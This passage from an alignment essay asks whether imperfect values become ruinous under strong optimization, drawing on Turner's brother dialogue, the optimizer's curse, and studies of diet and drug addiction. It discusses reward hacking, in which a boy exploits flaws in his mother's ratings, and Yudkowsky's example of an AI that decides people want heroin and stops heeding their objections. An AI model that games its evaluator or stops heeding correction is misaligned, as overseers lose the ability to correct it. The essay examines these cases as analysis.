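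Pope (2023) makes a more basic objection, that the analogy compares the wrong things. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* argues against the prediction that an AI's abilities will at some point leap ahead while its good behaviour fails to keep up. People who make this prediction often treat the ancestral environment as training and the modern world as deployment. Pope points out that nobody alive today learned anything in the ancestral environment. Each brain starts learning afresh and, at a conservative two updates a second, makes about 1.2 billion updates in twenty years. Selection makes one slight adjustment per generation, mainly to the equipment that does the learning. Pope therefore sees modern people and their ancestors as separate training runs in different environments, and isn't surprised that they turned out differently. If we use humans as evidence about AI,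 Pope would rather compare AI training with how one person's experiences and reward circuitry produce that person's values.

This is a strong point against reading contraception as a case of a system going wrong after deployment. It is weaker against the broader worry, because somebody still has to choose an AI's rewards. Developers do this partly by trial and error, discarding what works badly, which looks a little like how natural selection shaped human reward circuitry.

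Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who has reviewed this exchange, finds reasons in it for both reassurance and concern. He thinks the two sides disagree partly because some people picture an AI that learns and acts largely on its own, as a person does, while others picture one that people supervise closely as it learns. If he is right, more facts about human birth rates won't resolve the disagreement. Byrnes is mostly pessimistic, though he suggests some approaches that might work.

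### Food that people wish they wanted less

Oreos appeal to the same taste for sugar as sucralose, but many people who overeat are unhappy about it. In the US national health survey for 2013–16, nearly half of adults said they had tried to lose weight in the past year. These people are judging what they eat by what they themselves want, not by what natural selection favored.

The best-controlled evidence on how food alters intake is a trial by Kevin Hall and colleagues (2019), *Ultra-Processed Diets Cause Excess Calorie Intake and Weight Gain*. Twenty adults of stable weight lived in a US National Institutes of Health hospital for four weeks. In random order, they spent two weeks on ultra-processed food (industrial products made largely from refined ingredients and additives) and two weeks on minimally processed food. The researchers matched the calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt offered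 on the two diets, and told participants to eat as much or as little as they liked.

Participants ate about 500 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet. They gained 0.9 kg on average in two weeks on that diet and lost 0.9 kg on the other. They rated the two diets as about equally pleasant, so it is hard to argue that they accepted the weight gain for extra enjoyment. They ate the ultra-processed meals faster, which may partly explain why they ate more.

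The trial was small, with twenty people over a month, and it measured calories rather than regret. Participants were told to eat freely, so eating more didn't mean breaking a resolution. The trial does show that a change in the food supply can make people eat much more without deciding to. That fits the pattern of slow losses, in which no single meal looks like a mistake. Companies also shaped the proxy here, since they design these products to sell.

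Drugs that imitate the gut hormone GLP-1 give a more direct test of which of their desires people endorse. In a 2017 crossover trial by John Blundell and colleagues, 30 adults with obesity ate 24% less over a day after twelve weeks on semaglutide than after twelve weeks on a placebo, and reported less hunger and fewer cravings. In *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults with Overweight or Obesity* (2021), John Wilding and colleagues followed 1,961 people for 68 weeks. Those on semaglutide lost 14.9% of their weight on average, compared with 2.4% for those on a placebo.

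Taking a drug like this means acting to want food less. In a November 2025 poll by the health research organisation KFF, about one American adult in eight was taking a GLP-1 drug, though some were taking it for diabetes. Almost everyone would refuse Soares's offer to remove the enjoyment of scenery, which would also interfere with a desire that selection left behind. Yet millions of people pay for a drug that weakens their appetite, and put up with the nausea it can cause. That is good evidence that they don't endorse the strength of their appetite, much as Frankfurt's unwilling addict doesn't endorse his craving.

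This evidence is imperfect. Some people take the drugs because others judge them by their weight, and thinness can be a proxy too. Many users also stop within a year, often because of cost or side effects. Wilding's team followed some of their participants for a year after treatment ended, and those who had taken semaglutide regained about two-thirds of the weight they had lost. Their appetite had presumably returned, whether or not they wanted it to.

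## Caring for a brother

Natural selection also made people fond of their relatives, and hardly anyone takes a drug to weaken that fondness. But unlike appetite, this fondness is directed at another person with his own wishes. If imperfect values lead to disaster under enough optimization, we should expect a much more capable Turner to wreck his brother's life while trying to improve it.

Turner worked through this in 2022, in an imaginary dialogue with Yudkowsky. He wrote both parts and doesn't claim that Yudkowsky would endorse the lines given to him. Turner supposes that nobody builds advanced AI, lifespans lengthen, and he slowly becomes very old and very clever. He still doesn't expect his brother to regret the result. He also considers the reverse, in which his brother becomes a superintelligent dictator. He thinks that might be bad for other reasons, but he expects the future would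 still contain a lot that Turner values. The reversed version is probably the better test, since Turner knows his own values better than his brother's.

He concludes that one of three things must be true:

1. His brother cares about him perfectly, so optimization has no errors to magnify.
2. His brother, as dictator, would produce a future that is worthless by Turner's values.
3. The argument from imperfect values to ruin is wrong.

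Turner chooses the third. He published the dialogue with a note calling its presentation somewhat confused, and he gave a fuller diagnosis in later essays. The dialogue is still a good place to start, because it commits him to explaining where the argument fails.

### The raffle

Turner accepts the mathematics behind the argument. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if their estimates are right on average, because the highest estimate is usually one that erred upwards. The wiki entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes their example of three options that are all worth zero. If the estimates are typically off by 1, the highest of the three averages 0.85, so the chooser overestimates the chosen option by 0.85 on average.

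In Turner's version, a raffle winner chooses one prize. One of the prizes is a book worth 10, and the winner's estimate of its value has a standard deviation (the typical size of an error) of 1. The others are widgets worth 1 each. They are harder to judge, so the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of 4. The winner takes the prize with the highest estimate.

With 50 prizes, there are 49 widgets. According to the table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, the highest of 49 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.24 standard deviations above the mean. The best-looking widget therefore gets an average rating of 1 + 4 × 2.24, or about 10, which is also the book's average rating. The same calculation for other numbers of prizes gives:

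| Prizes | Average rating of the best-looking widget | Chance that the winner takes a widget |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.1 | 6% |
| 10 | 6.9 | 12% |
| 50 | 10.0 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 14.0 | over 99% |

The chance passes one half at about 56 prizes. More choice makes the winner worse off, but the mistake never loses them more than 9, because every widget is worth 1. A catastrophe requires an option that is terrible but can look wonderful, which is why Yudkowsky's example of ten actions includes some that lose money.

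Smith and Winkler also proposed a remedy, which is to trust noisy estimates less. Suppose the winner knows that prizes in raffles like this are worth 2 on average, with a standard deviation of 3. Using the usual formula for combining bell curves, she keeps 90% of the gap between a book's rating and 2, but only 36% of the gap for a widget. A book rated 10 drops to 9.2 and a widget rated 14 drops to 6.3, so she takes the book. But, as *Goodhart's Curse* points out, this works only if her background figures are right. If she wrongly thinks that widgets are as easy to judge as books, the widget drops only to 12.8 and she takes it.

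### Two children

Turner answers that people seldom choose the way the raffle winner does. When he compares three research projects for the coming month, he may reject the best one because he was grumpy when he considered it. That is a mistake, but he doesn't expect it to be fatal. He thinks the curse comes in degrees, and that its extreme form depends on a particular way of making decisions.

He illustrates this with a mother whose son has been getting into trouble at school. She can make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would rate as working hard. At first, the boy would behave much the same either way. But if he cares about her ratings, he will start to exploit them as he gets cleverer. He notices that she has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly gives higher ratings to plans that keep her son near the gym. Eventually he works out that if he writes a strange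 string of symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head 63 degrees to the left, his model of his mother returns a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine.

A boy who cares about working hard has no reason to do any of this, because scribbling on a blackboard isn't hard work. He may misjudge what hard work involves, but he isn't looking for ways to misjudge it. Turner means this when he says that values steer optimization and that people do not optimize against them. A boy trying to get the highest rating would gain by exploiting any flaw in it, whereas valuing hard work helps determine which plans a boy thinks of and which he drops.

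This is also why Turner thinks a value can be imprecise without being fragile. On the shard theory view, a liking for sweets might consist of thousands of small learned tendencies, one of which makes a hungry person salivate at the word "candy". Someone who lost that tendency would still like sweets. Similarly, a pupil who cares a little more about grades and one who cares a little more about learning will study differently, but both will probably do well at school.

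The last step is reflection. People can predict where a line of thought will take them, so their values can also influence how they think. Turner knows that if he rated a vast number of plans for improving himself and adopted the top one, the result might well be worse than doing nothing. Because he cares about his brother, he wouldn't choose a plan that way. He gives the example of a man who is kind everywhere except at one holiday home, where he becomes abusive towards his wife. If the man knows this while he is elsewhere, he will avoid the house and try to get rid of the anger.

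Several commenters asked Turner what distinguishes the two kinds of agent. He had written a short program to show how an agent that values diamonds might plan. It proposes changes to a plan and keeps those that its diamond-valuing part scores higher. One commenter objected that this looked like an ordinary score maximizer. Turner replied that the two kinds of agent would think of different plans because training had rewarded them for different things. Only an agent trained to please a judge, he said, would be likely to think of studying the judge. He admitted that he had no satisfactory general definition of the difference.

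The same commenter asked how the mother could be sure of getting the right boy. She might get one who values doing difficult things, enrols in harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades. He isn't tricking anybody, but his mother would still regret the result. The brother needs protection both from an agent that exploits errors in its own judgement and from one that sincerely pursues slightly different values. Turner's distinction explains why an agent need not exploit its own errors, but it doesn't explain why an agent with slightly different values would be safe for someone else.

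### What introspection can show

Turner's evidence is mainly introspective. He imagines having the chance to become a cleverer person who would harm his brother, and finds that he would refuse. One commenter replied that this only shows what he would do if he noticed the harm, and that he might not notice, because his sense of any gap between his plans and his brother's wishes is imperfect. The commenter also recalled being sure, at age five, of things about their adult self that turned out to be wrong.

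That seems a fair objection to relying on introspection, and the reversed example only partly avoids it. Turner has good access to his own values, but he still has to predict how a superintelligent version of his brother would behave, and nobody has observed such a person.

The commenter also suggested that Turner's first option, perfect care, is less absurd than it sounds. "I want whatever my brother wants" may be a simple enough aim for someone to have exactly, even if they often misjudge what the brother wants. Those misjudgments are mistakes of fact, which more information can correct. If Turner cares in this way, his example doesn't show that imperfect values are safe, because his aim was already right.

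In *Goodhart's Curse*, Yudkowsky considers giving an AI an aim of this kind, and he expects the error to reappear in the definition of what people want. In his example, programmers define human values by reference to human brains. The AI knows little about brains at first, so it learns from people's objections to what it does. Later it scans a brain in detail and concludes that, by the programmers' definition, people want heroin more than anything, and from then on it learns nothing new from their objections.

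Turner would presumably stop if his brother shouted, and that may be the most important feature of the example. The brother has many chances to object and understands most of what Turner proposes, but this could change if one brother became much cleverer than the other. Another commenter asked whether Turner would give his brother advice that the brother couldn't understand but would accept on trust. If he did, the brother's agreement would be much weaker evidence that Turner had understood his wishes, because the brother couldn't check the advice.

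### Kinship and search

In the dialogue, the imagined Yudkowsky isn't surprised that Turner cares about his brother, because natural selection favoured care for relatives over many generations and built complicated machinery to produce it. Turner replies that this explains where the mechanism came from but not how it works, just as saying that a car has been to the garage doesn't explain why it is so fast. He also finds it unlikely that selection gave people a flawless concern for their brothers when it never made them value genetic fitness.

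Turner is right that the history doesn't explain the mechanism. But the history still matters to the comparison with AI, because an AI system would come to care about people by a different route, if at all. The example of the brother shows that some process can produce care that works well in ordinary life, but not that training a neural network can.

One commenter gave culture more of the credit, arguing that people learned to care well because those who received clumsy care complained for thousands of years and often had the power to make their carers listen. The commenter thought that a medieval person with godlike power would impose some mistaken idea of a good life on everyone they loved. Another commenter doubted this, pointing out that ancient Greek philosophers already valued flourishing over mere pleasure. Neither offered evidence about people who had actually gained great power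 over their families, which would be more informative than speculation.

The imagined Yudkowsky also says that humans don't search hard enough to suffer the worst of the curse. The real Yudkowsky has proposed "mild optimization" as one way to avoid the problem, meaning an AI design that pursues its goal without pushing it as far as possible. Turner complains that nobody has told him what "powerful enough search" means, so he can't tell whether people fall short of it. He has a point, because without an independent test of how hard people search, weak search could be used to explain any case where humans behave well, and so it explains very little.

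In the raffle, at least, the phrase means the number of prizes. Turner describes thinking of five plans for a day with his brother and picking the one that sounds most fun. A raffle winner with five prizes takes a widget only 6% of the time, even though she has no protection against her own errors. So if Turner's brother usually enjoys the day, that may be because Turner's values guide his planning well, or because a bad plan that looks good is unlikely to turn up among only five. Ordinary family life is consistent with both explanations, so we can't use it to decide between them.

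### Habits that become principles

Another commenter agreed that Turner's account fits most people most of the time, but argued that it stops fitting as a mind matures. Suppose a pandemic closes the school of the boy who values hard work, and he goes to live on a tropical island with his grandmother, who bakes cakes and never scolds him. He can hear the sea, and his lessons are recordings that he can always watch tomorrow. Nothing there triggers the school habits that used to keep him working. He could drift until he formed new ones, or he could tell himself that he wants to work hard, list likely distractions and plan around them. Planning works much better, but it turns a set of habits into an explicit goal, which he can pursue to an extreme.

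The objector thinks that capable minds keep doing this. A person who has learned to be on guard when something crunches in a dark forest realizes that the point is to avoid predators, and then that the point of avoiding predators is to avoid death. Combined with a wish for happy relatives and a well-supplied tribe, the wish to avoid death becomes a general belief in human prosperity. Similarly, a kind person who doesn't kill, cheers people up and is a good friend might combine these habits into utilitarianism and end up harming people for the greater good. *Value Formation* describes this development as a path from a bundle of heuristics to a superintelligent optimizer.

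The alignment researcher Richard Ngo has a similar idea in *Value systematization*. He uses the term for the process of an agent learning to see its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. He considers this the most plausible way for advanced AI systems to acquire far-reaching goals that conflict with what people want. If Turner likewise came to see love for his brother as one instance of promoting wellbeing in general, he might no longer give his brother's own wishes any special weight.

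Another commenter replied that people use their existing values to decide whether to adopt an explicit goal, and would probably resist a goal that was going to replace those values. Someone who values time with their family, for example, is unlikely to put it off for several years to work out an exact ranking of possible family lives. The commenter also doubted that many kind children grow up to abandon their kindness for an ideology. Even people who call themselves utilitarians seem to make most of their decisions much as they did before they adopted that view.

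The objector answered that this is because most people don't take their ideologies seriously, and that a superintelligence would. They also conceded that no human has yet finished turning their values into a single explicit goal, which makes the objection hard to test on people. Soares expects the first AI minds to be a tangle of interconnected parts, whose behaviour will depend on how they resolve their internal tensions. Carlsmith thinks this describes human minds pretty well too, which would make it harder for pessimists to argue that only AI has this problem.

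Turner expects a mind that cares about something to foresee and avoid changes that would undermine the caring. That is plausible for a sudden change, such as an offer to make a man cleverer at his brother's expense, but less so for a gradual one, because each step from habit to principle could look to him like a moral improvement.

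## Drug addiction

Turner expects a mind to foresee and avoid changes that would undermine what it cares about. People who become addicted to drugs often fail to do this. Almost every young smoker has heard that cigarettes are hard to give up, and many start anyway because they expect to stop in time.

Addiction is also the case whose mechanism researchers understand best. According to shard theory, reward circuitry forms a person's values by strengthening the thoughts that led to a reward, and addictive drugs act directly on that circuitry. If a drug can make people want it far more than anything else they care about, addiction is the strongest human example of a learning process overriding a person's values.

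Researchers disagree about what addiction is. *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (Redish, 2021) describes a shift from defining it as a lack of will to defining it as a disease. Most definitions include using a drug despite the harm it does, and most of the disputes are about why people do this.

### A learning signal that never settles

Dopamine is a chemical messenger between brain cells. *It's the biology, stupid! Proxy failures in economic decision making* (Sacco, 2024) gives the usual view among neuroscientists, that short bursts of dopamine mark a prediction error rather than pleasure, as newspapers often suggest. A prediction error is the gap between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. When a thirsty monkey gets a squirt of juice it didn't expect, its dopamine cells fire in a burst. Once the monkey has learned that a light comes before the juice, the burst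 comes with the light, and the juice itself produces none.

Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, turned this idea into a model of addiction. He started from a standard learning rule, in which V is the reward an animal expects from its current situation. Leaving out the discount for delay, the prediction error is

δ = R + V(next) − V(now)

where R is the reward the animal has just received. After each step, V(now) rises or falls by a fraction of δ. Suppose a lever delivers a reward worth 1 and nothing follows it. A rat that expects nothing has an error of 1 on its first press, so its estimate rises. After a few dozen presses the estimate is close to 1, the error is close to 0, and learning stops.

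Cocaine raises dopamine chemically, whether or not the rat expected it. Redish represented this with an extra amount D, and set the error to D or the usual error plus D, whichever is larger. The error is then always at least D, so the rat's estimate never stops rising. In his simulations the drug had an ordinary reward of 1 and a D of only 0.025. If the estimate moves by a tenth of the error each time, it reaches 1 as before but then rises by 0.0025 with every dose. After 400 more doses the rat values the lever at 2, although the reward is still worth 1.

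Redish's simulated users still responded to alternatives and to costs, but less as they gained experience. Raising the cost reduced their use of natural rewards about twice as steeply as their use of the drug. He suggested that this is why offering drug users vouchers or money only partly reduces their cocaine use, and why such offers should work best early in an addiction.

A 2007 experiment contradicted one of Redish's other predictions. If an animal already knows that a tone predicts food, it learns little about a light added later, because the food is no longer a surprise. Psychologists call this blocking. Redish predicted that blocking would never occur with cocaine, because the drug always produces an error signal, but Leigh Panlilio and colleagues found that it did in rats. Redish himself thought it highly unlikely that a drug's value grows without limit, and he got similar results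 from a version of his model in which each dose weakened the effect of dopamine by 1%.

Redish's model at least shows clearly how a proxy could fail within a single mind. The failure is what Manheim and Garrabrant call causal Goodhart, because the drug raises the signal without the benefit that usually causes it. By the model's own standard the rat is wrong, because V is an estimate of R and the estimate is too high. But Redish chose the value of R, so we can't learn from the model what a human user cares about.

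### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish wanting a reward from liking it, though the two usually go together. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so researchers can roughly judge how much a rat likes a taste. When Berridge and Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine in some rats' brains, the rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, but they still licked their lips when sugar water was put in their mouths. Mice with unusually high dopamine went after a sweet reward more eagerly than other mice but showed no sign of liking it more.

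Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine drives wanting. They think repeated drug use makes the wanting system overreact to the drug and to reminders of it, sometimes for years, while enjoyment stays the same or fades. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) models the pull of a reminder as depending on both what the animal has learned and its brain state at that moment. A smoker who has gone months without a cigarette may therefore feel a sudden strong urge after a few drinks, without having learned anything new about cigarettes.

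Redish thought that V corresponded roughly to wanting, so the two theories partly agree, but they differ over the mistake an addict makes. In Redish's theory, the addict expects too much from the drug, whereas Berridge and Robinson think an addict can correctly expect the next dose to disappoint and want it anyway.

If addiction can make people want a drug more than they like or value it, we can't measure how much they value it by what they give up for it. A man who sells his car to buy heroin has shown how much he wants heroin, but he may not like it much or think it worth a car. Even someone who thinks behaviour usually reveals values has good reason to doubt that it does in addiction.

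### Mice that accept a shock

Cocaine affects several chemical messengers, so experiments with cocaine can't show that dopamine alone causes addiction. In *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction* (2015), Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues stimulated dopamine cells in mice without the drug. They used a virus to make the cells respond to light and ran an optical fibre to them, so that a mouse could press a lever to switch on a laser and trigger its own dopamine release.

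All the mice learned to press the lever for laser stimulation. For twelve days they could get up to 80 stimulations in each two-hour session, and they were soon getting all 80 within the first hour. When the researchers returned some of the mice to the box after a month away, the mice persistently pressed the lever for the light that had accompanied the laser, although the laser no longer came on.

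The researchers then paired every third stimulation with a mild electric shock to the feet for four sessions. The shock was strong enough to make mice stop pressing for sugar completely. Some mice cut their stimulations by more than 80%, others by less than 20%, and only one fell in between. The mice that carried on were no less sensitive to pain on a separate test.

Mice taking cocaine split in the same way. In the 2015 paper, 17 mice stopped taking it when shocks began and 5 carried on. *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum* reports a later experiment with the same shocks, in which 27 mice stopped and 8 carried on. Across both experiments, 77% of the mice stopped. The 2015 paper cites earlier work in which about one in five rats that learned to take cocaine met the researchers' criteria for addiction.

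These differences are hard to attribute to genes, because the mice in a 2018 follow-up were genetically identical (Medical Xpress, *Drugs of abuse*, 2018). That study, *Stochastic synaptic plasticity underlying compulsion in a model of addiction* (Pascoli, 2018), found that the mice that carried on had a stronger connection from the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that helps to weigh options, to the dorsal striatum, which helps to select actions. Strengthening the connection in mice that had stopped made them press compulsively, and weakening it in the others had the opposite effect. This is much better evidence that the connection affects compulsive pressing than a correlation would be.

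Repeated dopamine stimulation is therefore enough to make some animals accept a punishment that they wouldn't accept for sugar. Pressing for dopamine also seems to lack a natural stopping point. Mice press less for food as they get full, but Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, found no such decline when pressing stimulated dopamine cells in a nearby area.

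The experiments can't show that the persistent mice fail by their own values, because a mouse, as far as anyone knows, has no considered view of how it ought to spend its day. Someone could defend the mouse's rationality by saying that it likes the laser more than it dislikes the shock. Armstrong and Mindermann described the same problem for human behaviour.

### Sweet water and company

In most of these experiments the animal can take the drug or do nothing, in a bare box. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* (2007), the French neuroscientist Serge Ahmed and his colleagues let rats press one lever for intravenous cocaine or another for water sweetened with saccharin, but not both. According to the review *Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models*, 94% of the rats preferred the sweet water over 15 days of training. Larger doses of cocaine didn't change this, and neither did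 a history of escalating cocaine use. Some rats that had started out strongly preferring cocaine switched.

In *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* (2010), the same group measured how strongly rats preferred sweet water to cocaine. Eleven rats had to press a lever twice for cocaine, while the number of presses required for sweet water rose in steps, to as much as 16 times that, until the rats switched to cocaine. Across the group's experiments, fewer than 15% of even the heaviest cocaine users continued to prefer the drug.

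Social contact can also draw rats away from drugs. *What does a dollar mean to you?* describes an experiment in which Marco Venniro and colleagues let rats that had learned to take cocaine press a lever to reach another rat. Every rat chose the other rat over cocaine every time, unless the researchers delayed the meeting for long enough or punished the choice. Another review, *Dopamine Circuit Mechanisms of Addiction-Like Behaviors*, reports that social contact that rats find rewarding can protect even those with long experience of drugs.

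The evidence does not show that sugar is more addictive than cocaine. *Sugar addiction* concludes that, on other tests, rodents are less motivated to get sucrose than cocaine or heroin. In Pascoli's laboratory, a shock that stopped every mouse from pressing a lever for sugar didn't stop all of the mice from pressing for cocaine. Timing may also affect which reward animals choose, because they taste sweetness at once while injected cocaine takes some seconds to peak. The choice also depends on the drug, as Ahmed's group found in 2013 that about half the rats preferred heroin to sweet water after long daily access to heroin.

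These experiments show that a laboratory animal's drug-taking depends heavily on what else is available. Most rats choose a good alternative over the drug, but a minority still choose the drug. With cocaine, that minority was smaller than the share of mice that accepted shocks.

### Soldiers, patients and households

People have also moved from one set of alternatives to another, most famously when American soldiers came home from Vietnam. Heroin was cheap and pure in Vietnam. The sociologist Lee Robins surveyed returning soldiers in 1971 and found that 45% had used opium or heroin there, according to *Beyond America's War on Drugs*. About one in five reported having been addicted. Officials expected an epidemic at home, but *Bridging the Gap between Philosophers of Mind and Brain Researchers* reports that only 5% of those who had been addicted remained so in the first year after their return.

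Robins's later interviews showed that over three years, about half of the formerly addicted men used heroin again, but only about one in eight became addicted again. This is hard to explain if one dose restarts an addiction. However, the men were unusual in that they were young, most had not used heroin before the war, and coming home took them away from both the war and their dealers.

Outcomes are worse for people who find heroin at home. *Patterns and Predictors of Heroin Use, Remission, and Psychiatric Health* reports on an Australian study that followed people with heroin dependence for 18 to 20 years. Among those interviewed, the share who had used heroin in the past month fell from 98.7% at the start to 24.4% at the end, with almost all of the fall in the first eleven years. These figures leave out the people whom heroin had killed.

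National surveys include people who never seek treatment. In 2011, Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues published two analyses of a survey of more than 43,000 American adults. They estimated how likely users of each drug were to ever become dependent on it, and how likely dependent people were to eventually recover, defined as going at least a year without symptoms of dependence.

| Drug | Users who ever become dependent | Dependent people who eventually recover | Years until half have recovered |
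|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 68% | 84% | 26 |
| Alcohol | 23% | 91% | 14 |
| Cocaine | 21% | 99% | 5 |
| Cannabis | 9% | 97% | 6 |

These figures are probably too optimistic. They rely on people's memories and extrapolation over whole lifetimes, and household surveys miss prisoners, many homeless people and the dead. People counted as recovered can also relapse. Even so, the common claim that most users never become addicted holds for alcohol, cocaine and cannabis, but not for cigarettes.

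In contingency management, clinics reward patients for drug-free urine samples. In a 1994 trial by Stephen Higgins and colleagues, 40 people with cocaine dependence received counselling, and half also earned vouchers. The first clean sample earned $2.50, and each consecutive one after that earned a little more. In the voucher group, 75% completed the 24 weeks of treatment, compared with 40% of the others. The voucher group's longest continuous period without cocaine averaged about twelve weeks, compared with six for the others.

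Many writers take these results to show that addicts choose to use drugs, and the results probably do show that addicts are not helpless. But people who will skip cocaine for a few dollars in vouchers this week often didn't skip it to save a marriage or a job, which they surely valued more. The sensible explanation is that the vouchers were close and certain, while divorce was distant and each dose made it only slightly more likely. If so, the patients' response to the vouchers is evidence that they had been failing by their own values before the trial began.

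### Smokers who wish they had never started

In a 2004 study, Geoffrey Fong and colleagues surveyed more than 8,000 smokers in the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia. About 90% agreed that they would not have started smoking if they had their lives over again. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, about two-thirds of American smokers in 2022 wanted to quit and half had tried in the past year, but fewer than one in ten had succeeded.

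Regret at having started is weaker evidence than it seems. A smoker may wish she had never begun and still think it is worth carrying on, because stopping would now make her miserable. Athanasios Orphanides and David Zervos argued in 1995 that perfectly rational people could end up with such regrets. People don't know at first how prone they are to addiction, so it may be sensible to experiment, though some who do will become addicted. Others will stop, and the survey misses them because it includes only people who still smoke.

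Failed attempts to quit are harder to explain away, and another test is whether smokers will risk their own money to make themselves quit. In the Philippines, Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers a savings account in which they would lose their own money if they failed a urine test six months later. Only 11% signed up. The economists reported in 2010 that smokers offered the account, including the large majority who declined it, were three percentage points more likely to pass the test than smokers who were not offered it. The difference lasted at least a year. The account paid no interest, so smokers who signed up gained nothing from it except pressure to quit.

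Scott Halpern and colleagues compared deposit contracts with plain rewards in an American trial of 2,538 people, published in 2015. Some were offered $800 for quitting smoking, while others had to put down $150, which they would get back with a further $650 if they quit. Ninety per cent of those offered the reward accepted it, but only 14% of those offered the deposit contract did. After six months, 16% of the reward group had stayed off cigarettes, compared with 10% of the deposit group and 6% of smokers who got only the usual help. Among people who would have accepted either offer, though, the deposit worked much better.

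A minority of smokers will risk their own money to stop themselves smoking, which is strong evidence that they are conflicted about smoking. Refusing to do so is ambiguous, because some smokers may not want to quit, while others may expect to manage without help, or expect to fail and lose the money.

### Four accounts of why people carry on

The US National Institute on Drug Abuse officially holds that addiction is a brain disease, and its director, Nora Volkow, is the best-known defender of this view. On this account, repeated drug use changes the circuits for reward, stress and self-control until the person can no longer reliably stop. Addicts then fail by their own values much as Frankfurt's unwilling addict does, because they want to stop and their brains prevent it. *Bridging the Gap* calls it puzzling that Volkow entertains the idea of compulsion despite so much evidence that addicts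 respond to circumstances. Defenders, notably Markus Heilig and colleagues in 2021, have replied that a condition can be a disease even if people recover from it without treatment, and that surveys count many mild cases. That seems a good defence of the word "disease", but it means accepting that compulsion comes in degrees.

The psychologist Gene Heyman argued in *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* (2009) that addicts choose voluntarily but compare the next dose with the next few hours without it, when they ought to compare a life with the drug and a life without it. Suppose a sober day is worth 10 to someone who hasn't been using, and a day with the drug is worth 12. Regular use damages health, work and friendships, which takes 8 off the value of every day, sober or not. A regular user then gets 4 from a day with the drug and 2 from a day without it. Taking the drug always makes that day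 better by 2, but someone who takes it every day gets 4 a day instead of the 10 they would get if they never used it.

Heyman's addict never acts against their own judgement about what to do today, so looking for akrasia or damaged brain circuits would not reveal the failure. But the addict would reject the whole pattern if they saw it, which makes it a failure by their own values, of the same kind as Nadia's lost friendships. This account also explains why people often quit when a new job, a child or an ultimatum makes them think about the coming years instead of the coming evening.

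*A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988) argues, by contrast, that addiction is not a failure by the person's own values. In its model, addicts know that using a drug now will make them want it more later and will harm their health and finances, and they account for this in a consistent lifetime plan. They may be unhappy, but they would be unhappier without the drug. Their addiction may reflect only bad luck or a strong preference for the present.

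In support of the theory of rational addiction, Becker, Murphy and Michael Grossman showed in 1994 that smokers cut down when they expect prices to rise later, as forward-looking people would. Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi replied in 2001 that people who look ahead but give the present too much weight would do the same. A better test is whether cigarette taxes make smokers worse off. Becker and Murphy's theory implies that they do, but a smoker who wants help quitting may benefit. Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan compared American states and Canadian provinces over time and found that higher cigarette taxes made people who were likely to smoke happier. This is survey evidence about averages, so it doesn't rule out some rational addicts, but it counts against the theory as an account of smokers in general.

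The philosopher Hanna Pickard, who has also worked in a clinic for people with personality disorders, thinks addiction has no single explanation. Her latest book, *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage with Nothing but Cocaine?*, takes its title from the rat experiments. She describes addiction as drug use that persists although it is bad for the person, and thinks we should ask why each person keeps using. Some use drugs to relieve misery when they have few other ways to do it. Some are in denial about the harm. Others hate themselves and half intend the damage, or have built a life and an identity around being an addict and can't picture another.

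Pickard's account is the most useful for deciding who has failed by their own values, because the answer differs among the drug users it describes. Someone in denial has misjudged the facts, and would probably choose differently if they saw them clearly. A homeless man who takes heroin because the alternative is a cold night with nothing to look forward to may be choosing the best of his terrible options. Self-hating users are ruining their own lives, but perhaps not failing by their own values, since they have stopped caring about their own good. To call this a failure by their own values, an observer would have to appeal to what they cared about before, or would care about if they were well.

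### Dopamine as a proxy

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct attempt to treat addiction as an instance of Goodhart's law. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed it in 2024 with more than a dozen commentaries. The dead rats come from Hanoi in 1902, where French officials paid a bounty for rat tails and residents responded by breeding rats. John, Caldwell and colleagues argue that in every such case, a regulator with a goal rewards agents according to a proxy, and this creates pressure that pushes the proxy away from the goal.

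In addiction, the regulator, agents, goal and proxy are all within one person. The regulator is the brain network that prioritizes possible actions. The agents are the neural representations of those actions, which compete for limited time and attention. The goal is the person's fitness, utility or wellbeing, and the proxy is dopamine and the connections it strengthens. Taking a drug raises dopamine without serving the goal, so the brain strengthens the representation of drug-taking. As dopamine sensitivity falls, the person needs larger doses and other activities lose their appeal.

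John and colleagues think the brain needs a proxy. It can't observe wellbeing directly, evolution couldn't anticipate every chemical that would raise dopamine, and choosing between a meal and a nap requires a common scale. But they regard proxy failure as a pressure that can be restrained. Most people control their own drug use, and laws and other people help. They also worry that calling addiction a brain disease draws attention away from its social causes.

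Some commentators think the article leaves out what makes addiction special. Ainslie (2024) points out that the same reward process produces addictions and ordinary choices, so we can't tell them apart by whether dopamine is involved. In his view, a drug has taken over someone's reward system only if it creates temporary preferences, as when a person wants it tonight but didn't last week and won't tomorrow morning. He argues that a stable preference for the drug would differ from a normal goal only in its effect on fitness, which people don't care about.

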